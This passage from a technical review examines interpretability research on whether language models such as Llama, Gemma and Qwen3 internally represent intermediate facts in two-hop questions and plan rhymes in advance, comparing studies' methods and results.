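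In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues made much gentler changes, scaling one neuron in the "say a capital" group to between zero and twice its normal activation across 50 questions about state capitals. In most of the questions, this could change Llama's answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The prompt never mentions Texas, so Llama must have worked out the state. It is less clear whether Llama had been using the state to find Austin, because this neuron could promote capitals however the model found them.

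A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automated the grouping and labelling. The system records which words in the prompt drive each neuron and which next words the neuron promotes, then groups neurons with similar records across all the capitals questions. A language model labels each group. To score a label, another model uses it to predict the group's effects on the output. On eight hand-picked groups from the Dallas circuit, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real effects, compared with 0.65 for predictions based on a human expert's labels.

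They then set each group to zero in turn. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4% |
| Most other groups | little change |

The first change is more informative than most earlier interventions because setting the neurons to zero removes only their normal contribution, without adding a signal that points away from Texas. The drop is also larger than it looks, since Austin's odds fell 25-fold, from about 28 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. The rise of "Oklahoma" makes sense if Llama no longer represented the state as Texas and defaulted to neighbouring Oklahoma, because "Oklahoma" is also the first token of that state's capital, "Oklahoma City".

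But the group combines neurons for Dallas and Texas. If Llama went straight from Dallas to Austin, removing the Dallas neurons would hurt the answer just as much. The result shows that Llama normally relies on this group, but it doesn't separate the effect of the Texas neurons from that of the Dallas neurons. Austin also remained the most likely answer without the group, so other neurons or attention heads must carry some of the same information. That redundancy may be why most groups had little effect on their own.

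### The intermediate entity in 97 of 100 graphs

The neuron studies examine the Dallas question in detail but provide little evidence on how often a state or country appears between the city and the capital. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu looked for this intermediate state or country in 100 graphs from Gemma-2-2B. Half of their prompts asked for the capital of the US state containing a place, and half for the capital of a country.

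They used per-layer transcoders and kept only the 40 to 80 most influential nodes in each graph. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then sorted the descriptions into groups. In 97 of the 100 graphs, one group was for the right state or country. In two of the other three, features for the state or country were present but GPT-5 mini hadn't grouped them. In the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

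GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and Gemma's most likely answers when it grouped the features, so it might have labelled a vague collection of them "Texas" simply because Dallas is in Texas. The instructions told it to take names from the feature descriptions, and another result suggests that it mostly did. When Patel and colleagues ran the same procedure on Gemma's neurons, the graph for Burlington had no Vermont group, even though GPT-5 mini was given the same prompt.

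A correct label still doesn't show that Gemma uses the group to find the capital, since "Dallas" may activate Texas features whatever the question is. Running the procedure on prompts such as "The mayor of Dallas is" would be a useful control. If nearly all of the resulting graphs also had a Texas group, the 97 would mostly reflect what Gemma associates with cities.

Labels can also be coherent without describing the mechanism. Patel and colleagues tried their method on about 200 addition problems, a task whose steps earlier graphs had revealed. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups were named after a step in the arithmetic, while most were named after digits or symbols in the prompt. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, a language model picked the feature that belonged to a group from ten candidates 87% of the time.

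Patel and colleagues also tested whether altering a group changes the answer, which gives stronger evidence than finding the group. Setting the group for the intermediate entity to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the right answer more likely. Both effects also appeared on prompts that Gemma had got wrong. In those cases, Gemma had the right state or country but still failed to name the capital, which is why finding the group isn't enough evidence on its own.

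These interventions are milder than Anthropic's, and unlike interventions on ADAG's "Dallas Texas" group, they target the state or country alone. But they used constrained patching, which prevented part of the model from responding to the change.

Neurons do worse in this comparison than in Arora and colleagues' results. GPT-5 mini grouped 60.2% of the transcoder features but only 21.6% of the neurons, which suggests many neurons don't have a clear meaning on their own. This doesn't mean the transcoder graphs are more accurate, because a transcoder's training favours features that are easy to describe, whether or not the model uses them.

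### How much of the answer passes through the state

None of these experiments in Gemma or Llama measures what share of the support for the answer "Austin" comes through the intermediate step "Texas". The standard way to measure that share is causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a change into a part that passes through an intermediate quantity and a part that bypasses it.

Let $Y(c, s)$ be Austin's lead over Sacramento, in logits, when the prompt names city $c$ and researchers set the model's internal signal for the state to $s$. The total effect of changing Dallas to Oakland is

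$$Y(\text{Dallas}, \text{Texas}) - Y(\text{Oakland}, \text{California})$$

The part that passes through the state is

$$Y(\text{Dallas}, \text{Texas}) - Y(\text{Dallas}, \text{California})$$

and the direct part is

$$Y(\text{Dallas}, \text{California}) - Y(\text{Oakland}, \text{California})$$

The effect that passes through the state and the direct effect add up to the total effect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Austin leads by 6 on the Dallas prompt and trails by 6 on the Oakland prompt, a total effect of 12. Researchers copy the state signal from the Oakland run into the Dallas run at its normal strength, and Austin goes from leading by 6 to trailing by 3. That change of 9 is the effect through the state, and the remaining 3 is direct. The shares could differ if the researchers started from the Oakland prompt and inserted Texas, so they should try both.

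*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to two-hop geography puzzles whose prompts begin with solved examples. It uses the indirect effect to locate the parts of the model that matter, such as attention heads. One test copies a head's activity from a prompt that involves a different place and asks for a different kind of answer. If the head encodes the place, the model should switch to the new place but still give the kind of answer the original prompt asked for. For the Dallas question, a similar test could copy activity from a prompt about the largest city in California. "Sacramento" would point to a signal for the state, while "Los Angeles" would suggest that the patch had carried over an answer.

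The hard part is to copy the state and nothing else. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) does this in a specially trained model that passes information through the same layers several times. The researchers used a probe to find the directions in the residual stream that distinguish one entity from another, then replaced only that part of the state:

$$h' = h + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

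Here $h$ is the original state, $h_{\text{donor}}$ is the state from another run, and $P$ keeps only the entity directions. On chains of ten facts, these patches steered the final answer. The control patched in the same entity from a run that had reached it by a different relation. The model then kept its original answer in more than 99% of cases, so the patches are unlikely to have worked by damaging the model.

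The same two tests would suit Gemma or Llama well. Copying the state signal from a prompt about Houston should leave the answer as "Austin", since Houston is also in Texas. Copying it from a prompt about Oakland should move the answer towards "Sacramento". With all signals at normal strength, the size of that move would directly estimate how much the model relies on Texas.

### When models know both facts but can't combine them

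Even a large share for Texas wouldn't show that these models can combine facts in general. Their ability to do so seems to depend heavily on whether the facts appeared together in the training data.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with invented facts, which no model could have memorised beforehand. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall the separate facts, and could combine them if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

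The models did better than chance when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. The paper suggests that a model can learn from a shared document to go directly from Russ to Showing. The same might be true of Dallas and Austin, which would explain the shortcut in the Haiku and Gemma graphs.

Models could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked it who created a given person's favourite. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it could only answer when it could recall both facts, it combined them in a little under a third of those cases. No document linked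 the fictional person to the answer, so this is clear evidence that a model can take two steps internally, though it often fails to.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the intermediate entity is in the wrong form for the second lookup. A model that learns "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce Hay as an output, but to answer the two-hop question it has to use Hay as an input.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something very similar in small transformers trained from scratch. They trained the models on some facts both alone and within two-hop questions, and on other facts only alone. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop questions during training, but otherwise stayed near chance.

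The lower layers formed the right intermediate entity even in the cases that failed, so the fault lay in the upper layers. When a model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact from an intermediate entity. Further training of the upper layers on this lookup, or making them share weights with the lower ones, greatly improved the results. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a simpler remedy for small models, which is to add training examples in which the model just repeats the intermediate entity.

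These small models are very different from Gemma, but they show that a clear Texas signal and a stored fact about the capital of Texas may not be enough to produce "Austin". The swaps in Gemma suggest that its second step works for most states, but rarely asked questions may be more like the cases that failed.

Larger models can sometimes combine facts that rarely appear together. The January 2026 post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Probably few documents mention both Tesla's age at death and radon, the answer, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. But accuracy doesn't show how a model found the answer,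 and outside researchers can't check whether either model represented Tesla's age, 86, as an intermediate step, because the weights aren't public.

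## Whether other models plan their rhymes, August 2025 to April 2026

Researchers reproduced the Texas swap in Gemma-2-2B, so a small open model was enough to check much of the two-hop finding. Rhyme planning has been harder to reproduce. Between August 2025 and April 2026, three groups tested whether open models plan rhymes when completing couplets. One concluded that Gemma-2-2B improvises. Another concluded that every model it tested plans, even at 1 billion parameters. The third found that models of up to 14 billion parameters represent the right rhyme sound in advance but rarely use it to choose the words leading up to the rhyme.

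Much of the disagreement is about backward planning, because forward planning is a weak test when the task is to rhyme. Any model that rhymes has to use the sound at the end of the first line, so if researchers change that sound, the rhyme should change too, even in a model that only looks back for it when the second line is nearly finished. The words before the rhyme are more informative, because only a model that plans backward chooses them to lead up to the rhyme.

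### Gemma-2-2B and the carrot couplet

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-2B. It continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes with "grab it", but "crunchy" suits a carrot much better than a habit, so the model may have selected the rhyme only at the last moment.

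To check, they looked for features that met two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding.** The feature's decoder vector, translated directly into logits, must have a word that appears later in the output among the words it promotes most.
- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting a multiple of that vector at an earlier token must change the next token, change at least one more token before the later word, and remove the later word from the output.

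They counted a feature as planning if it met both criteria, and as improvisation if it promoted the later word but mattered only immediately before it. This test is somewhat looser than the paper's informal definition, which requires an influence on every token in between.

The features came from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but learn to reconstruct an activation from itself, here each MLP's output. Gemma has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at every position in a 100-token prompt would take about 42 million experiments. The researchers therefore kept only a circuit of 20,000 to 30,000 features at particular positions for each word Gemma produced. Each circuit was large enough to recover at least 60% of the original prediction with everything else set to zero. They then grouped features that promoted the same later word and steered each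 group together.

On the carrot couplet, no features met both criteria. When the researchers examined the circuit for "habit" by hand, they found one group of features for speech sounds and another for compulsion, which responded to phrases such as "had to grab". A habit is a kind of compulsion, so the two groups together could produce the word. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step, and suppressing them didn't change the words before it. In Haiku, by contrast, suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording three words earlier.

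The method can detect planning when it is present. Of 60 programming problems that Gemma solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest unclassified. In one of the planned cases, Gemma had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which meant writing the index 1 later in the line. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", Gemma closed the bracket where it had previously written a comma, and the program failed its tests.

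The negative result on rhyme is limited, though. It comes from a single poem, and it relies on autoencoders that Google trained on the base version of Gemma. These autoencoders cover only the MLPs' outputs, so they could miss information that attention carries.

The first criterion may also be too narrow, because it requires a feature that promotes a particular word, and a model could plan to end on a sound without having chosen the word. Gemma did have features for sounds, and a feature for "-abit" might not promote "habit" strongly enough to count. The result is good evidence that Gemma didn't choose "habit" early, but weaker evidence that it had no plan for the sound. The negative result fits later experiments in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), where intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B.

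### Steering 23 models towards a new sound

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues steered models towards sounds instead of words, without using transcoders. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They had both a base and an instruction-tuned version for all but one.

They define forward planning as representing some property of a later word at an earlier position. Backward planning is using that representation to produce the words in between, and it succeeds if those words make the later word more likely. A rhyme sound is a property of a word, so under this definition a model can plan without choosing a specific word.

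They used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family, 85 for building steering vectors and 20 for testing them. To steer from family $A$ to family $B$, they used the vector

$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5 \times \left(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A\right)$$

where $\bar{x}_A$ is the average residual stream, at one layer and one token, over the first lines in family $A$. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each line and keeps what the lines in a family share, which should mainly be the sound. A multiplier of 1 would shift the state by exactly the average difference between the families, so 1.5 is fairly gentle compared with the interventions on Haiku.

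They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, choosing the layer and token with the largest effect. For each of 20 pairs of families, they had the model write a second line 50 times for each of the 20 test lines, making 1,000 couplets per condition.

When steered toward a new rhyme, almost every model produced it about as often as it produced the correct rhyme without steering. The steered rate was substantially lower only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming without steering.

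In every model, steering worked on the last word of the first line. This shows that the sound at the end of that line determines the rhyme, but an improvising model would give the same result. Adding an "-ight" vector to the word "wing" may make the model treat the first line as if it ended in an "-ight" word, and the model could then rhyme with that ending without any plan.

#### Regenerating the last word

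The test for backward planning is more informative. It has three steps:

1. The model completes a couplet. After a first line that ends in "reddish brick", for example, it writes "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every".
3. The model supplies a new last word, and they count how often it belongs to the "-ick" family.

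Once the first line is removed, only the rest of the second line can make an "-ick" word more likely. If the model wrote the rest of that line without regard to the rhyme, "-ick" words should be no more common after it than after lines written for other rhymes. In all 23 models, words with the intended rhyme were more common after lines written for that rhyme than after lines written for others.

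The researchers then did the same with steered lines. The models supplied the new rhyme about as often as they had supplied the original rhyme after unsteered lines. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". "Golden" makes "light" a likely ending even for a reader who hasn't seen the first line.

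Maar and colleagues conclude that all of these models plan, from 1 billion parameters up, but that planning is weaker in the smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models. The team found a similar effect in question answering, where steering a model from "elephant" towards "whale" also made it more likely to write "a" instead of "an".

#### How much the regeneration test shows

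A model can pass this test by planning only a word or two ahead, because the researchers delete just the last word. When they steered Gemma 2 9B away from "brick", the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick" became "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". "Sun and" strongly suggests "rain", but the first five words didn't change, so Gemma could have retrieved the new rhyme sound after "enduring" and adapted only the end of the line.

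Meaning is another possible explanation. Many common "-ight" words, such as "night", "light" and "bright", have related meanings, so first lines that end in them probably describe similar scenes. The steering vector might then carry some of this subject matter as well as the sound. A line steered towards "-ight" would be more likely to mention gold or stars, and the model could later supply "light" from the topic alone. The researchers balanced the training data so that no single word dominated a rhyme family, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Comparing rhyme families whose words have related meanings with families whose words don't would help test this explanation.

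They had much less success steering towards a particular word. They tried to make two of their models end a line in either "night" or "light", which rhymed with the first line. Steering changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. These models may therefore represent a sound in advance, whereas Haiku represented candidate words. But the researchers built the steering vectors from only a handful of couplets, so the vectors may have been poor.

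### How Qwen3 finds a rhyme

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, published in April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders to study five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it plans both forward and backward. Ameisen also co-wrote the March 2025 papers on Haiku.

They did find that some models plan over short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the cases requiring "an" right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the models that succeeded, features for the planned word were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely.

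For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the models couldn't rely on memorised poems. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a true rhyme, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", also count.

They then drew attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In the larger models, the graphs had a common pattern. One couplet by the 14-billion-parameter model goes "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Its graph suggests the following steps:

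1. At the end of the first line, some features represent the "-ayed" sound and others mark the end of a line of poetry.
2. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
3. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active.
4. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings the "-ayed" sound into the second line.
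5. The sound features promote "laid", and end-of-line features then stop the line.

Several interventions support this account. After only three tokens, the researchers amplified the features for an approaching line ending, and every model except the smallest rhymed more than two tokens early. Some rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the same features reduced rhyming below 20% on couplets the models had rhymed every time. Redirecting five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, but by less.

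The account also explains what makes the model attend to earlier tokens at the right moment, which Haiku's graph left unexplained. Haiku also has features for the approaching end of a rhyming line, so it may retrieve a planned word in a similar way.

#### Steering Qwen3 to a new rhyme

If the sound features at the end of the first line are a plan, changing them should change both the rhyme and the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original sound features by −3 and added the features of a randomly chosen couplet with a different rhyme, at 7 times their usual activation. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% when words with a shared vowel are counted.

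They compare the 40% with the 60% of couplets that the largest model rhymes without steering. This makes the 40% look better than it should, because they steered only on couplets the model had already rhymed. Still, random damage would rarely produce one particular new sound, so the features clearly influence the rhyme. They count this influence as forward planning.

Steering also changed the middle of the line. In the two larger models, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than unsteered lines sampled at random. This could be mistaken for backward planning, so the researchers checked whether the new words suited the new rhyme.

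They kept the first line and left the steering on. They then gave the model either its original second line or the steered one, with the last word removed, and counted how often it supplied the new rhyme. If the steered line led up to that rhyme, the model should have supplied it more often after that line than after the original, but the two rates were about the same.

They also switched the steering off and counted how often the model returned to the original rhyme. It did so nearly every time after the original wording, but only about 60% of the time after the steered wording. The steered wording may have suited the original rhyme less well, but replacing the original wording with any other reasonable line might have caused much of the drop. They had selected couplets in which the original wording led to that rhyme, so a rate near 100% was to be expected with that wording, and 60% is about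 what the largest model achieves on first lines in general.

The larger models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. In a few couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", were active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features in fragments of children's stories, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the steered outputs made sense, contained the word and led up to it.

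### Why the two studies disagree about backward planning

Maar and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those of Hanna and Ameisen, which is true of some of them. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the next word only towards the end of the second line. They set the activity of these heads to what it would have been under steering, leaving the rest of the model unsteered. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. Gemma therefore seems to retrieve the rhyme sound late, much as Qwen3 does.

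But one study reports successful backward planning in every model and the other reports very little. They differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23, from four families | 5, all Qwen3 |
| What they changed | the average difference between two rhyme families | selected sound features |
| Strength | 1.5 times the average difference | −3 times the old features, 7 times the new |
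| First line during the final test | removed | kept |
| Steering during the final test | off | on |
| Comparison | lines written for other rhymes | the model's original line |

The choice of models probably explains some of the disagreement. Qwen3 models are weak at rhyming. Maar and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rhymed slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 in their tests. But they also found backward planning in Qwen3, so the choice of models can't explain all of the disagreement.

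One group also changed more than the other. It used the average difference between rhyme families, which includes everything that tends to differ between their lines, such as meaning as well as sound. Hanna and Ameisen changed only sound features, and only through the MLP outputs. To prepare for "light" by writing "golden", a model needs some information about the meaning of the coming word. The average difference could supply this, but a feature for the "-ight" sound probably couldn't. Whether that counts in favour of planning depends on whether the meaning comes from candidate words the model already represents or merely from the subject matter of the lines used to build the vector.

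Strong steering may have made backward planning harder to see in Qwen3. Multiplying a few features by 7 could disturb the middle of a line, which would explain why the wording changed so much but fit the new rhyme no better.

The most important difference is probably in the final test. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so the model must predict the last word from the rest of the second line alone. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place, which favours the old rhyme, and keep steering towards the new one. These two strong influences on the last word make a small contribution from the wording hard to detect.

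To see how much this could matter, suppose the steered wording multiplies the odds of the new rhyme by 1.3 (all the numbers here are invented). With the first line removed, the probability might rise from 3% to 3.9%, and 20 pairs of families with 1,000 couplets each should be enough to detect that small change. With steering on, the same factor would raise the probability from 40% to 46%. The researchers could easily miss this difference on 100 couplets, because a rate of 40% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

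If the wording multiplied the odds by 4, however, the rate with steering on would rise from 40% to 73%, which they would almost certainly have noticed. So their result is good evidence against strong backward planning from these sound features, but not against a weak effect. Both studies could be right about Qwen3 if it adapts its wording only slightly to the rhyme.

They also differ on what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues take any earlier words that make the rhyme more likely as evidence of successful backward planning, so "sun and" before "rain" would qualify. Hanna and Ameisen treat a phrase like "in the night" as local planning, which they distinguish from planning a whole line.

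Researchers could settle this by deleting the last two words of the line, then three, then four, and having the model finish the line each time without seeing the first line. If the advantage for the intended rhyme disappeared once "golden" was gone, the model would have prepared for "light" only at the last moment. An advantage that remained with half the line deleted would mean the model had been writing towards the rhyme for much longer.

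### Whether missing rhyme features could explain the null result

Hanna and Ameisen identified sound features automatically from the ten tokens that activated each feature most. All ten had to be shorter than five characters, and no single word could account for more than five of them. At least seven had to begin with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. The researchers say that most of the selected features were relevant, but that the rules missed a fair number of others.

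Such features are easy to miss because Qwen3 often represents a rhyme with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, each of which can cover several spellings. Any features the rules missed would have kept representing the old sound while the researchers added the new one.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced Qwen3-14B's whole internal state at the last word of the first line with the state from a line with a different rhyme. The model switched to the new rhyme in 63% of samples, compared with about 40% when Hanna and Ameisen steered selected features. The gap suggests that those features carried only part of the rhyme information, although the two experiments used different couplets and the 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts.

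Missing sound features probably weakened the steering and may have hidden a small backward effect, but they are a less convincing explanation for the whole null result. The steering was strong enough to change many of the rhymes and much of the wording. If Qwen3 normally used the sound features to choose its wording, the new words should have suited the new rhyme at least a little better.

The rules could also have hidden backward planning by rejecting features that respond mostly to one word, such as "rabbit" and "habit", which Haiku seemed to plan with. The steering experiment therefore tested whether Qwen3 writes towards a sound, not whether it writes towards a word it has already chosen. Hanna and Ameisen found word features when they inspected the graphs, but only in a small minority of couplets and only within the second line. If Qwen3 often chose a word at the end of the first line,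 they would probably have seen it, unless the transcoders lacked the right features.

Replacing the whole state at the end of the first line would avoid this problem, because it would transfer both sounds and chosen words. Researchers could then apply the regeneration test to the resulting lines. If the wording still didn't favour the new rhyme, missing features couldn't be the reason.

### What model size may explain

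Larger Qwen3 models did better on nearly every measure. They wrote "an" correctly more often, followed the steered rhyme more often and changed more of the line in response. The transcoders worked better on larger models, but that only partly explains the improvement. When Ma and Rui replaced the whole state at the last word, the share of lines with the new rhyme rose from 1% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 76% in the one with 32 billion parameters.

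Hanna and Ameisen suggest that forward planning appears first because backward planning is harder to learn. The model has to represent a later word and also learn how to prepare for it, and that preparation differs between contexts. Learning to choose "an" before "accountant" does not help it build a line towards "laid". A model may learn such skills only after it has exhausted simpler ways to improve its predictions.

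Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. The model predicts each word of an existing text and is then given the correct word, whatever it predicted. A model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake doesn't make the next prediction harder. When a model writes its own text, it has to continue from its mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen therefore suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output might do more to encourage planning.

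Haiku may plan more than these models because it is larger. Anthropic hasn't published its size, but Hanna and Ameisen describe Claude as vastly larger than Gemma-2-2B. Size can't be the only factor, because a small Gemma 3 model rhymed slightly better than a Qwen3 model eight times its size. Instruction tuning matters too. Nainani and colleagues found that the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B improvised on 11 programming problems and planned on 13. The base version solved all 11 of the first group but only 7 of the second. Haiku differs from the open models in size, training data and later tuning, and these studies can't separate the effects.

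Haiku also hasn't been given the same test of backward planning. The evidence that it writes towards a rhyme is that steering changed its wording. Steering changed Qwen3's wording too, but the new wording didn't suit the new rhyme any better. Anthropic could apply the regeneration test to the 500 lines it sampled for each experiment on the carrot couplet. The version without steering doesn't require access to Haiku's internal activity, since the researchers only need to delete the first line and the last word and have Haiku finish what remains.

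## Where in the text a model holds its planned rhyme, April to May 2026

A model can rhyme well without planning ahead if it attends to the last word of the first line when it reaches the rhyme. In Haiku, steering changed the rhyme only when applied at the line break. That token has no sound of its own, so an earlier step must have put the rhyme information there. An open model that relies on its line break in the same way has prepared at least part of the rhyme before it starts the second line.

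That would be closer to the claim about Haiku but would not fully match it, because Haiku's line break held features for particular words. A model could copy the sound of "fright" to the line break and still not choose "night" until just before writing it.

Two studies from April and May 2026 examined where in the text open models hold a planned rhyme. Their conclusions differ on whether very small models have a planning site and on which methods can find one.

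### How patching separates the two positions

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a first line that ends in "fright", and replaces its internal state at one token with the state from a run on the same line ending in "fear". Doing this at "fright" in an early layer isn't informative, because the line break can still pick up the new sound from the patched word. Patches in later layers are more useful:

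| Patch in a late layer | Model looks back at the last word throughout | Model has moved the rhyme to the line break |
|---|---|---|
| At the last word | new rhyme | old rhyme |
| At the line break | old rhyme | new rhyme |

If patching the last word of the first line stops changing the rhyme partway through the network, and patching the line break starts changing it at about the same layer, the model has probably moved the rhyme information from the word to the line break. But the model could also have copied the original sound from the last word to tokens in the second line at an early layer. The test can't rule this out, because patching the last word at a later layer wouldn't undo the copy.

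### Early commitment in two small models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model settles on an answer early, certain attention heads carry it to the output, and no later layer reverses it. Jacopin looked for this pattern in Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), using two public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma, with about 426,000 and 2.5 million features, and one for Llama, with about 524,000.

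Gemma never rhymed when it had only one line to continue, but it rhymed 78% of the time after a couplet with a different rhyme. Jacopin therefore used four-line poems with the last word missing. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words and inserted a feature for "around", one token at a time. The probability of "around" rose to 46% when this was done at the last token, but stayed near 0.000005% at every other token. The pattern was the same in Llama, with a peak of 78% for "that".

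The paper presents this as a replication of the steering result on Haiku. It does reproduce the pattern of an effect at one token and none at the others, but that token comes directly before the missing rhyme, where an improvising model would show the same effect. Intervening at the line breaks did not change the rhyme. In the September 2026 follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin accepts that the line-break effect did not replicate.

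#### The attention heads

Jacopin then looked for attention heads that connect the end of the poem to the earlier rhyme word. Under the same kind of intervention, attention to that word changed most in three of Gemma's 208 heads. The share of attention on the word fell from 32% to 27% in head 5 of layer 21, and rose from 11% to 13% in head 6 of layer 20 and from 49% to 51% in head 4 of layer 17.

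The head experiment gives useful information about something that Anthropic's graphs leave out, but a small shift in attention doesn't show that a head affects the rhyme. Showing that would require switching the head off or replacing its output. The experiment also used token 23 as the planning site, although steering had worked at token 31, the last in the prompt. Token 23 is apparently the word "about", where steering the same features had not changed the rhyme. These heads may well be how Gemma attends to an earlier rhyme, but they are not evidence that it stored a plan.

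The Gemma measurements also come from a single prompt per CLT, although head 5 in layer 21 ranked first with both CLTs. In Llama, a different head ranked first on each prompt.

#### Whether later layers can reverse the choice

To test the last part of the pattern, Jacopin forced "around" at the final token and then added a feature for "back" in the last three layers, at up to twice the strength. "Around" rose from 46% to 51%, and "back" stayed below 0.002%. This is weak evidence about choices Gemma makes without intervention, because Jacopin had forced "around" right before the output.

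Jacopin also suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to hold a planned rhyme, but the evidence is very thin. Two of ten couplets rhymed when Gemma used every layer, eight when it skipped layers 24 and 25, and none when it skipped layers 22 to 25. Jacopin treats the suggestion as a hypothesis, partly because Gemma and Llama differ in much more than depth.

### How far these results depend on the transcoders

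Unlike Anthropic's researchers, Jacopin had no attribution graphs, and instead searched for features whose decoder vectors best matched the model's own vector for a word. Such features push a model to produce the word immediately. They work best right before the output, so the search method favoured the last token.

The follow-up supports this explanation, since randomly chosen features usually peaked there too. But none of them raised its own preferred word above 0.3%, while the selected features reached 48% for "around" in Gemma and 85% for "that" in Llama. So the method mostly determines where the peak occurs, and only the peak's height reflects what the features represent.

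The suppression also did not disturb an existing plan, because neither the suppressed features nor the inserted ones were active at the last token in an ordinary run. "Suppressing" an inactive feature only adds a signal that points away from it. Jacopin had previously reported some of these features as active because the code mistakenly gave the CLT the residual stream from after the MLP instead of before it.

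The results also depended heavily on the CLT. For the same target word in Qwen3-0.6B, the best result was 0.9% with one public CLT and less than 0.001% with another.

#### The claim that other methods can't see planning

The April paper calls CLTs necessary because six "residual-stream" methods failed to redirect a rhyme in Gemma. But several of the six inserted CLT features and differed mainly in how they selected them. None suppressed the features for the old rhyme, and Jacopin counted a success only if the target became the most likely next word. The successful CLT test suppressed the old rhyme and measured the target's probability, so a word could reach 46% without being the most likely. Jacopin gives both differences as reasons for the failures, which makes it hard to attribute them to the residual stream.

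In Jacopin's more persuasive comparison, adding the average difference between prompts about two countries changed "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%, but the same procedure gave less than 0.5% for each of 20 rhyme groups. The residual stream may still hold the rhyme information, since this result shows only that the procedure failed where Jacopin applied it. Maar and colleagues used average differences to steer rhymes in all 23 of their models, intervening at the last word of the first line. When Jacopin later tried their procedure on Llama 3.2 3B, the model's rhyme rate fell from 60% to 30%. The claim that only CLTs can reveal rhyme planning was therefore too strong.

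### Testing Gemma's line break without a transcoder

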